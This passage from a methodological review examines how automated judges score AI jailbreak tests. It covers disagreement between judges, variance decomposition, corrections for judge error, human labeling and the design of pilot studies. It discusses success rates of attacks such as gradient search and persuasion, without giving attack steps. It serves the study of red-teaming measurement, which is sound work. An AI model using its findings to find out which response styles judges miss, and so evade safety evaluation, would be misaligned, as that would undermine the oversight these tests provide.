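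In the experiments, the attacks ranked in the same order under both rules. The evidence is thin, though, because the main text describes an evaluation set of only 10 prompts, each attacked with five random seeds. An appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts and five seeds, but the published rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 results. For a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about 13 points either way with 50 results and 1.4 points with 5,000 (own calculation). Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it treats repeated attacks on one prompt as independent.

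Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between repeated runs, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. A response that the judge would flag 51% of the time at a higher temperature can get the same verdict as one it would flag every time.

### A study with three judges and 50,760 verdicts

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of judge disagreement on safety. The study collected responses from four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a general safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Three of the 144 responses dropped out. Each of three judge models then graded the remaining 141 responses eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures,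 for a total of 50,760 verdicts.

About 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Nearly all the variation came from a small group of borderline cases.

Messing has revised the paper several times, and the main result has changed. The third version, from April 2026, attributes 43.9% of the variance to disagreement between judges over particular responses, and less than 5% each to wording and temperature. The eighth and latest version, dated November 17, 2026, attributes 43.8% to the choice of judges and only 16.7% to disagreement over particular responses. The 43.9% and 43.8% figures are easy to confuse, but they measure different things.

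Both sets of figures fit the same data because the April figures are shares of the variance of a single verdict, while the November figures are shares of the variance of the average over the whole study. For that average, each variance component is divided by the number of conditions it is averaged over.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance of one verdict (April) | Divided by | Share of the variance of the average (November) |
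|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness | About 0.8% | 3 judges | 43.8% |
| Judge × response | 43.9% | 3 × 141 = 423 | 16.7% |
| Response | About 18% | 141 responses | 20.8% |
| Judge × wording | About 1.2% | 3 × 5 = 15 | 12.4% |
| Repeats and other residual variation | About 28% | 6,345 or more | Under 1% |

(The figures of 0.8% and 1.2% are own calculations, working back from the November shares. The same method gives 18% for responses, which matches the published figure.)

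The judges' average rates differed little, with a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points (own calculation). But these differences were averaged over only three judges, while the much larger disagreements about particular responses were averaged over 423 combinations. The eight repeats barely reduced the standard error. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording. The full design costs 120 times as much as the simplest one and would cut the error by only 5% more.

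### Why the change matters for rankings

An earlier version recommended adding responses first and judges second, because under its formula doubling the responses would reduce the variance of the average by 38.7%. That formula left out the judges' overall strictness. With the November shares, doubling the responses would reduce the variance by about 20% and doubling the judges by about 36% (own calculation), and the latest version accordingly recommends adding judges first.

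That advice is right for someone who wants to publish a safety rate. In a ranking, the judges' overall strictness and the effect of wording on each judge cancel out, provided that every model gets the same judges and instructions. These two effects account for 56% of the November total, so a tester who read only the latest version could spend a budget on judges to reduce an error that doesn't affect the ranking.

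The remaining disagreement between judges, over particular responses, may or may not affect the model rankings. Messing treats each pair of a prompt and a model's response as one item, so the judge-by-response figure mixes three effects. A judge may be harsh about a request whichever model answers it, which cancels when models are compared. It may be unusually harsh or lenient on one model's response to one request, which averages out over many requests. Or it may be harsher on everything one model writes, which doesn't average out. Messing says the method does not capture interactions between the tested model and the judge.

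The size of that missing part matters a great deal. With 94.2% of verdicts safe, the variance of one verdict is 0.942 × 0.058, or about 0.055, and judge-by-response disagreement accounts for 0.024 of that 0.055. If all of this disagreement varies independently from response to response, it adds about 0.7 points of error to the gap between two models in a test with one judge and 1,000 requests. If just 1% of it instead reflects a judge's consistent harshness toward particular models, that 1% adds 2.2 points of error to the gap, whether the test has 1,000 requests or 10,000 (illustrative, own calculation).

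### Which responses divide the judges

Agreement statistics usually don't separate these kinds of disagreement either. The most common is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two judges, p_o, with the agreement p_e expected by chance from how often each judge says "harmful":

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Researchers who tested 49 models against 19 attacks compared a rule-based judge, which looks for refusal phrases, with three language-model judges given identical instructions. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rule-based judge's kappa with each language-model judge was between 0.07 and 0.13. The language-model judges agreed with one another moderately well, although GPT-4o was stricter than the other two.

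Two judges can have a kappa near 0.1 and still rank models the same way if they differ mainly in strictness. Suppose a rule-based judge flags 60% of responses and a language-model judge flags 10%, all of which the rule-based judge also flags. They agree on half the responses, chance agreement is 42%, and kappa is only 0.14 (illustrative, own calculation). If the rule-based judge's extra flags were spread evenly across the target models, the ranking would be the same. For example, keyword matching and SR-Q ranked Nguyen and colleagues' three models in the same order despite giving very different success rates.

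The evidence on which topics divide judges is inconsistent. In the 49-model comparison, judges agreed most about sexual content and harassment, and least about malware and economic harm. Messing measured how often a judge changed its verdict when grading the same response again, and found the most noise for sex crimes (variance 0.033) and the least for specialized advice (0.001). The two measures differ because a judge can change its verdicts on individual responses in a category while its average stays close to that of other judges. Messing's result also rests on only about three prompts per category (36 prompts over 12 categories).

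An earlier version of Messing's study tested whether better judges agree more, using three panels of three judges each on 24 of the responses.

| Panel | Judge × response, share of variance | Judges' overall strictness, share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5) | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| Open-weight (GPT-oss-120b, Gemma 4, DeepSeek v3.2) | 28.3% | 0.3% |
| Closed frontier (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6) | 60.6% | 4.0% |

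Messing concludes that the disagreement is genuine and not a result of mixing strong and weak judges. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a panel of stronger models removes disagreement. But if 94% of these 24 responses were safe, only one or two were not, and the percentages could depend heavily on how each panel treated a couple of cases. The percentages are also shares of the total variation, and part of the increase for frontier judges comes from that total being smaller, because their verdicts varied less between repeats.

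The judge-by-response share of the random variation also depends on the scale. It was 44% when variation was measured in percentages and 87% in an earlier version that used log-odds, because small differences near 0% or 100% are large in log-odds. A tester planning a comparison of success rates needs the components of variation in percentage terms.

Disagreement between judges can be a warning that a verdict may be wrong. In a separate task about propaganda, Messing compared judge models with nine human raters on 50 responses. The models matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where verdicts varied least between judges and settings, and 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. In safety tests, agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

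### Changing the written policy

Judges usually receive a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed the policy but kept the material under review the same. That material was records of AI agents carrying out tasks, not responses to jailbreaks, so their figures apply only indirectly here. The four main judges were small commercial models or similar: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

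Some of the rewrites kept the meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved an exception to the front. Three people checked each rewrite against six features of the original, including its scope and its exceptions. Since a judge can change its mind without any rewrite, the researchers also sent the original prompt three times at temperature 0 and subtracted that baseline:

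Excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a plain rerun

Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Of these rewrites, moving an exception had the largest effect on three of the four judges. When Weng and colleagues switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The verdicts therefore depended on the policy's meaning, but also on differences in wording that should not have mattered.

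To find out whether the changes fell on hard cases, Weng and colleagues used a benchmark in which people had labeled every record twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. A record is clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Under rewrites that kept the meaning, between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear records, where such a change is unjustified. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, had no excess flips under these rewrites, but 31% of the verdicts it did change were on clear records.

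These rates would differ on an ordinary benchmark, because half of the records from the labeled benchmark were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% in the full set. A typical sample would probably produce fewer changed verdicts, but a larger share of them would be on clear records.

Wording had only a tiny effect in Messing's study, but Messing measured it differently. Weng and colleagues count every changed verdict, while Messing's variance component for wording measures how far the average moves. If a rewrite turns 50 of 1,000 verdicts from safe to unsafe and 41 from unsafe to safe, 9.1% of verdicts have changed, but the average has moved by only 0.9 points (illustrative, own calculation). The policies may also be more sensitive to rewording than the shorter grading instructions that Messing paraphrased.

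Changed verdicts matter most to a ranking when they are spread unevenly over the target models, which Weng and colleagues did not set out to measure. An intentional move from a strict policy to a lenient one, by contrast, changes the definition of harm, and it helps models with many borderline responses more than others. Two evaluations that use different policies can therefore rank two models differently even if neither contains an error.

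### Judges that are harsher on some models

Disagreement between judges that varies by target model, called the model-by-judge interaction, is the most damaging kind for a ranking and the least studied. Monteuuis and colleagues found a sign of it when they replaced the smaller Llama Guard judge with the larger one. Success rates fell more for larger target models, by up to 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Testers using the two judges would therefore measure different gaps between small and large models. The 20-point figure is also uncertain because the set of prompts was small.

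In the 49-model comparison, a language-model judge also separated commercial from open-weight models more clearly than the rule-based judge did. For Nguyen and colleagues' three models, the calculation in the second section gave a model-by-judge variance component of 0.006, about a third of the variance between the models. A panel of judges without keyword matching might disagree much less about which models are safer.

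Messing's verdicts could provide a better estimate without collecting new data, since the responses came from four known models and all three judges graded each one. The analysis would need separate terms for requests, target models and each combination of model and judge. The estimate would be rough, because with four models and three judges the interaction between model and judge would have only (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom. A 95% interval for its mean square would run from about 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate (own calculation, assuming normally distributed effects). Ten models and five judges would give 36 degrees of freedom and an interval from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

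## Can more judges or human graders correct a biased judge?

When two judges treat Aster and Birch differently, a tester can't tell from the verdicts alone which judge is right. The tester needs reference labels, usually from people, to count each judge's mistakes. A judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe responses it flags. If either rate differs between target models, two equally safe models can get different success rates.

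### How a judge's errors enter the success rate

Let α be the true share of harmful responses. The judge flags a share TPR of these, which contributes TPR × α to the measured rate. The other 1 − α are safe, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of them. The expected success rate is therefore

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two models that both give harmful responses half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each model, yet the expected success rates are 46% and 60%.

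| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 38% + 8% = 46% |
| The other model | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 45% + 15% = 60% |

(The TPRs and FPRs follow from the other figures; own calculation.)

The judge misses more of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of the other's safe ones. Its accuracy doesn't reveal this bias because accuracy combines both kinds of mistake. A larger sample doesn't remove this systematic error. Going from 200 to 20,000 responses per model cuts the standard error of the gap between the models from about 5 points to 0.5, but the expected gap stays at 14 points (own calculation).

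If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it shrinks but the order stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Aster's true rate of 6% is then measured as 14.2%, and Birch's 3% as 12.1%. If the judge's FPR on Birch is 13%, Birch's measured rate rises to 15.0% and the ranking reverses. If instead the judge's TPR on Aster falls to 60%, Aster's measured rate is 13.0%, still above Birch's 12.1% (illustrative, own calculation). The 3-point change in FPR has a larger effect than the 20-point change in TPR because nearly all the responses are safe.

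### Why a judge makes more mistakes on some models

Chouldechova and colleagues cite several reasons to expect such differences. In one earlier study, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Another study found that success rates fell as responses got longer, possibly because the judge's errors depended on length. Language models acting as judges may also favor their own writing.

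In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator gave the rewrites almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer, but wrongly flagged more of the safe ones.

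The story style also lowered the HarmBench classifier's FPR, from 22% to 14%. If two models both gave harmful responses 20% of the time, but one always used the original style and the other always used the story style, the classifier's measured success rates would be 35% and 24% (own calculation). The four judges in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

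*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform only slightly better than chance in tests of jailbreak resistance. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using repeated plain requests, two gradient searches, a random-perturbation attack and an iterative-refinement attack. People rated 6,642 responses (6,442 according to one passage) for harm from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

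The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. With about 100 responses in each group, that 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points (own calculation), so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

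These figures cover only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged as harmful, so they do not describe accuracy on ordinary output. This selection excluded nearly all plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. For the main comparison, the researchers also selected a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and model. Suppose a judge correctly labels all 900 of a target model's plain refusals and is right on 55% of its other 100 responses. The judge's accuracy on the full set is 95.5% (illustrative, own calculation).

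The paper's percentages also don't match its counts. It counts 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which is 22% and 78%, but it reports 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The percentages are probably wrong, because the paper says that responses became less common as the harm rating rose.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much higher accuracy than *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where judges performed near chance. On 400 human-labeled responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time. JADES, a judge that divides each request into smaller questions before scoring the response, agreed 92.3% of the time. JADES was also 95.2% accurate on 330 responses without refusals, 73 of which were harmful, so the absence of refusals can't fully explain the near-chance results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected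 only responses that had already misled or convinced another judge, which probably had a large effect. The two studies may also have defined harm differently.

Accuracy can still be misleading on Mu's second set. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were harmful. A judge that called everything safe would have been 78% accurate (own calculation).

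The warning in *A Coin Flip for Safety* matters most for any-of-K rates, where the effect of false positives grows with K. In one comparison, the researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. The random-perturbation attack went from the highest rate to the lowest. This correction removes false positives but can't add back harmful responses that the judge missed, because nobody labeled the unflagged responses.

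### What a panel of judges can correct

A panel of judges helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge misestimates the gap between Aster and Birch by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging five independent judges reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2 points (illustrative, own calculation). But if all five mistake Birch's style of refusal for a harmful answer, averaging does not remove that error.

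*A Coin Flip for Safety* found evidence that judges make the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but usually contradicted the human labels. Some of this could come from a general tendency to call responses harmful, which would make several judges wrong about the same safe responses. A majority vote would not correct that tendency either.

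The design effect for clustered prompts also applies to judges, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, at which nine judges provide as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 (own calculation). All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

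Repeated votes from one model can be even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of juries made up of a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. None of these three studies measured whether shared errors favored particular target models in a jailbreak test, but they show that a tester can't assume a bigger panel will remove such a bias.

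### Reversing the formula

If a tester knows a judge's error rates, solving the formula for α gives a corrected success rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

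The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows how it can fail. Maple and colleagues checked their panel of judges against 859 human-labeled responses. The panel missed 16.4% of the harmful ones, for a TPR of 83.6%, and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65% of responses to attacks. The corrected rate is

(18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −42%

The corrected rate is negative (own calculation), which is impossible. With a false positive rate of 37.9%, the panel would have flagged about 38% of responses even if every one had been safe. Even the most successful attack category, with a measured rate of 35.7%, has a negative corrected rate. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero, but here that would mean concluding that none of the attacks worked.

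More likely, the error rates from the labeled responses do not apply to the benchmark. If the panel flags harmful responses at least as often as safe ones, its FPR can't exceed the share of all responses it flags, so its FPR on the benchmark was at most about 19%. The 37.9% FPR on the labeled responses is less certain than 859 labels would suggest, because those responses come from only 15 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

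The labeled responses also came from a different mix of requests, attacks and models, which can change the FPR even with the same judge. Suppose a judge never flags plain refusals but flags half of all other safe responses. If those other responses make up 76% of the safe responses, the FPR is 38%. If they make up only 20%, it is 10% (illustrative, own calculation).

Maple and colleagues argue that comparing each model's rate with a reference model's rate removes part of the error that all models share, though they acknowledge that errors may vary between models and attacks. Even an FPR that is the same for every model affects this comparison, because it cancels when rates are subtracted but not when they are divided. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, true rates of 20% and 5% would be measured as 24% and 13.5%, so a fourfold difference would look less than twofold (illustrative, own calculation).

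### When a correction makes the ranking worse

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's J. As J approaches zero, small mistakes in the error rates produce large mistakes in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of correcting two models' scores with the same error rates. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points.

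J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting with separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The study did not involve safety, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreak tests. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals for both.

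Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts with human labels on a random sample of each model's responses:

Estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample)

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate. Unlike the inverted formula, this method doesn't divide by a small J. In Fiedler's biology example, it gave the right order but overstated the gap, which it estimated at 14.9 points with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

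### How many responses people need to label

If a judge catches 80% of harmful responses, the standard error of its measured true positive rate (TPR) is 8 points with a sample of 25 harmful responses, 4 points with 100, and 2 points with 400. With 100 harmful responses from each of two models, the difference in the judge's TPR between them has a standard error of about 5.7 points (own calculations). A hundred per model is therefore enough to detect a large difference in TPR, but not a difference of a few points.

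Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately by target model and attack. This requires many more labels than most studies collect. MLCommons' 859 labels cover 12 models and 10 attacks, or about seven responses per combination, and only some of those are harmful. Getting 100 harmful responses for each of the 120 combinations would take 12,000 in total (own calculation). Evaluators could use fewer labels by measuring the error rates for each model across all attacks and for each attack across all models, then checking the combinations that decide the ranking.

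At low success rates, most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so testers also need many labeled safe responses. The next table compares three ways of measuring the gap between two models whose true success rates are both about 5%. For each method, it shows how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label per model to get a standard error of 1 percentage point on the gap.

| Method | Judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses | Judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses |
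|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 950 | 950 |
| Inverted formula with separate error rates | 3,800 | 560 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 760 | 350 |

(Own calculation, assuming independent responses, a TPR of 80% and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts.)

With the weaker judge, the inverted formula needs four times as many human labels as using no judge. Prediction-powered inference always does at least as well as human labels alone, but with the weaker judge it reduces the human labeling by only a fifth. Reducing the judge's false positives may therefore help more than adding judges.

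### Choosing which responses to label

A random sample of responses may contain very few harmful ones, so testers often label extra responses the judge flagged. They must then weight the results to match the full test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) labeled 600 responses to check an automatic judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, they chose about half from responses the judge had flagged and half from the rest. They report that the judge missed 23.6% of harmful responses, based on the raw counts.

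That figure applies only if the judge also flagged about half of the responses in the full test. In the sample, 97% of flagged responses and 28% of unflagged ones were harmful. If the judge flagged 20% of all responses and these shares stayed the same, it would have missed about 54% of the harmful ones (illustrative, own calculation).

Timm and colleagues labeled 100 random responses from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review found none harmful. Without harmful responses, they couldn't calculate the judge's miss rate. But zero out of 100 still implies that each model's true rate of harmful responses is below about 3.7%, whatever the judge's errors.

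### When one human is not enough

People also make mistakes, which matter most when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and a reviewer mislabels 5% of the harmful responses and 5% of the safe ones. The reviewer then marks as many safe responses as harmful ones "harmful", so half of those labels are wrong. A perfect judge scored against these labels would appear to miss half of the harmful responses (illustrative, own calculation).

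Similarly, reviewers at first labeled 5 of GPT-5.5's 100 responses harmful. The judge had flagged none of the five, so it appeared to have missed 100% of the harmful responses. In a second review, people who could not see the earlier labels or the judge's verdicts decided that all five were safe. Across all four models, the second review covered the 84 responses on which people and the judge had disagreed, and it changed 18 labels.

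Reviewing only the cases where the first reviewer and the judge disagree makes the judge look better, since each changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement. It also misses cases where both made the same mistake. A second person should therefore check every disagreement, a random sample of agreements, and, when harmful labels are rare, every harmful label. Neither person should see the model's name or the judge's verdict. Timm and colleagues also had a second person label a separate 20% sample, and found a kappa of 0.80.

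MLCommons had nine people label the same 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response broke the rules, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behavior as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. Maple and colleagues do not say which agreement statistic they used. Agreement on the verdict can be higher than on its parts because, for most hazards, a top score on either part is enough to break the rules, so two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

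One person then labeled the other 819 responses. If that person was unusually strict, or stricter with one model's style, the error became part of the reference labels. The earlier agreement among nine people on 40 responses is somewhat reassuring, but 40 are too few to check for differences between 12 models.

The best number of raters per response depends on how contested the labels are. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget can be better spent labeling new items than relabeling old ones. But for disputed judgments about safety and toxicity, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item could range from 9 to 100, depending on the dataset and how the analysis treated differences between raters.

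## How is a pilot study run to estimate these sources of error?

Published studies seldom report the variance components of a jailbreak test, so testers usually have to estimate them in a pilot study. The pilot (the G-study of generalizability theory) is a small version of the planned test, with enough repetition to tell the sources of error apart. The tester first states the claim, marks each facet as fixed or random, and crosses as many facets as possible. After saving every response and verdict, the tester fits a statistical model, checks it, and reports each component with an interval.

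### The claim and its facets

A tester might want to claim that Birch resists persuasion, encoding and fictional-scenario attacks better than Aster, whichever competent judge applies a given policy. To support that claim, the tester would treat requests, judges and individual attacks as random, and the policy and the three classes of attack as fixed. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, made a similar choice for a Chinese writing exam graded by two people and seven language models. They treated the raters and the individual writing tasks as random, but fixed the two types of task, stories and emails, because every version of the exam would include both.

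The conditions of a random facet have to be interchangeable. Messing tried five wordings of the instructions for a general-knowledge test. One left out the request to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. With that wording excluded, differences among the other four explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. One unsuitable judge or attack could distort a jailbreak pilot in the same way. For grading instructions, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the November 2026 tutorial, recommends settling the rubric first, varying only irrelevant features such as the order of the criteria, and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

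### Collecting the data

For example, a fully crossed pilot with 8 models, 60 requests, 6 attacks (two from each class) and 2 responses per prompt produces 5,760 responses. Three judges each grade every response, which gives 17,280 verdicts.

The pilot's models should resemble the ones in the planned test. Messing simulated a "frontier" model with little noise and a cheaper one with more. Variance forecasts for the cheaper model based on the frontier model were off by 55% to 59%, and forecasts for the frontier model based on the cheaper one were off by 127% to 154%. Even so, using the forecasts to choose which improvement to make first led to the wrong choice in only 9% to 13% of cases.

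The data file needs one row per verdict, with codes for the model, request, attack, response and judge. The tutorial also recommends archiving the raw output and recording version identifiers and access dates, because companies update commercial models without notice.

The data also needs a row for each refusal and blocked request. Messing dropped three responses from the safety data because the models had refused. In a jailbreak test, dropping refusals would remove safe results, mostly from the models that refuse most often.

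### The formula

The R package lme4 fits this kind of model with a function called `lmer`. For the example pilot, the formula is:

```
harmful ~ 1 + (1|model)
  + (1|request) + (1|attack) + (1|judge)
  + (1|request:attack) + (1|request:judge)
  + (1|attack:judge) + (1|request:attack:judge)
  + (1|model:request) + (1|model:attack) + (1|model:judge)
  + (1|model:request:attack) + (1|model:request:judge)
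  + (1|model:attack:judge)
  + (1|model:request:attack:judge)
  + (1|model:request:attack:response)
```

Here `harmful` is 1 or 0, and the first `1` is the grand mean. A term such as `(1|attack)` gives each attack its own shift from that mean, and the software estimates the variance of those shifts. A colon marks a combination, so `(1|model:attack)` gives each model-attack pair a further shift.

| Term | What it measures | Divide by, in the planned test |
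|---|---|---|
| model | Real differences between models | Nothing: this is the signal |
| The seven terms with request, attack or judge but no model | Hard requests, strong attacks, strict judges and their combinations | Not needed for ranking, because they cancel |
| model:request | A model's particular weakness on some requests | Requests |
| model:attack | A model's particular weakness to some attacks | Attacks |
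| model:judge | A judge's harshness toward one model | Judges |
| model:request:attack | A weakness to one attack on one request | Requests × attacks |
| model:request:judge | A judge's harshness toward one model on one request | Requests × judges |
| model:attack:judge | A judge's harshness toward one model under one attack | Attacks × judges |
| model:request:attack:judge | A judge's harshness toward one model on one prompt | Requests × attacks × judges |
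| model:request:attack:response | Luck in a single response, which affects every judge that reads it | Requests × attacks × responses per prompt |
| Residual, which `lmer` adds itself | A judge's view of one particular response, and inconsistency in its verdicts | All four numbers multiplied together |

If the attack classes are fixed, the tester adds a term for each combination of model and class and counts it as signal.

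### Terms that one judge, one attack or one response cannot separate

A smaller pilot can't estimate every term, because some of them become indistinguishable.

| The pilot has only one | Which terms merge | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | model:judge merges with model | The judge's bias toward a model looks like a real difference in safety |
| Attack | model:attack merges with model, and model:request:attack with model:request | The ranking applies only to that attack |
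| Response per prompt | Luck in the response merges with model:request:attack | The tester can't tell how much extra responses would help |
| Verdict per judge on each response | A judge's inconsistency merges with its settled view of that response | The tester can't tell how much repeated verdicts would help |

The tester should delete the terms that merge into others, since software may otherwise divide the variance between them arbitrarily.

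Merging with the model term is the most serious problem, as the one-judge calculation for Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark showed. The mergers in the last two rows matter only to a tester deciding whether to add responses or verdicts. If the planned test will also use one response per prompt and one verdict per judge, the combined component is the right one to use.

### Two ways to estimate the components

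Analysis of variance (ANOVA), the method of the earlier hand calculation, works best when every combination has the same number of verdicts.

The other method, *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), picks the components that make the observed data most probable. It is called "restricted" because it corrects for having estimated the average from the same data, much like dividing by n − 1 instead of n in an ordinary variance. REML can handle missing combinations. In the tutorial's simulated data, the two methods agreed to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no REML estimate by more than 0.001. Gaps that depend on the outcome, such as missing refusals, can still bias the estimates.

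ANOVA can produce negative variance estimates. Suppose eight similar models face eight attacks, and the mean square is 0.040 for models and 0.050 for the interaction. The estimated model component is then (0.040 − 0.050)/8, or about −0.001. If the models were equally safe, just over half of such pilots would produce a negative estimate (illustrative, own calculation). REML in `lmer` stops at zero and reports a "singular fit". Messing notes that this is routine for small components and recommends reporting it openly. An estimate of zero from three judges is weak evidence that the true component is zero, so the tester shouldn't conclude that one judge is enough.

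Gringras shows how much the choice of analysis can change the estimate with only six models. The coefficient of 0.251 mentioned earlier came from ANOVA. REML, which could include a model with a missing benchmark result, gave 0.37. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gave 0.58, and restoring the data excluded from the main analysis gave 0.00. All four intervals included zero, so the estimates don't contradict one another.

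Python users have a simpler tool, documented in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026). It uses ANOVA, sets negative estimates to zero and predicts the coefficient for tests of other sizes. It handles only models, items and repeats, so it can't separate attacks from judges. It also rejects data with any model-item-repeat combination missing.

### Checking the fit

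A useful check is to refit the model leaving out each judge in turn, then each attack. When Messing did this with the three safety judges, the judge-related share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83%, compared with 73% when all three were included. A much larger change would have meant that one judge was responsible for most of the result.

Because a variance can't be negative, the usual likelihood-ratio test of whether a component is zero gives a p-value twice as large as it should be. Without a correction, this makes it too easy to dismiss a real source of error. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends instead deciding whether to keep a component by how much it changes the conclusion. A component that lowers the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.6 belongs in the model, while a statistically significant one that leaves the ranking unchanged may not be worth keeping.

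### Why three judges or eight models are so few

The precision of a component depends on its degrees of freedom. In the example pilot, the 95% intervals are:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Interval, as a multiple of the estimated mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 2 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| Models | 7 | 0.44 to 4.1 |
| Model × judge | 14 | 0.54 to 2.5 |
| Model × attack | 35 | 0.66 to 1.7 |
| Model × request | 413 | 0.88 to 1.15 |

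(Own calculation, assuming normally distributed effects. The intervals for yes-or-no verdicts with few successes can be wider.)

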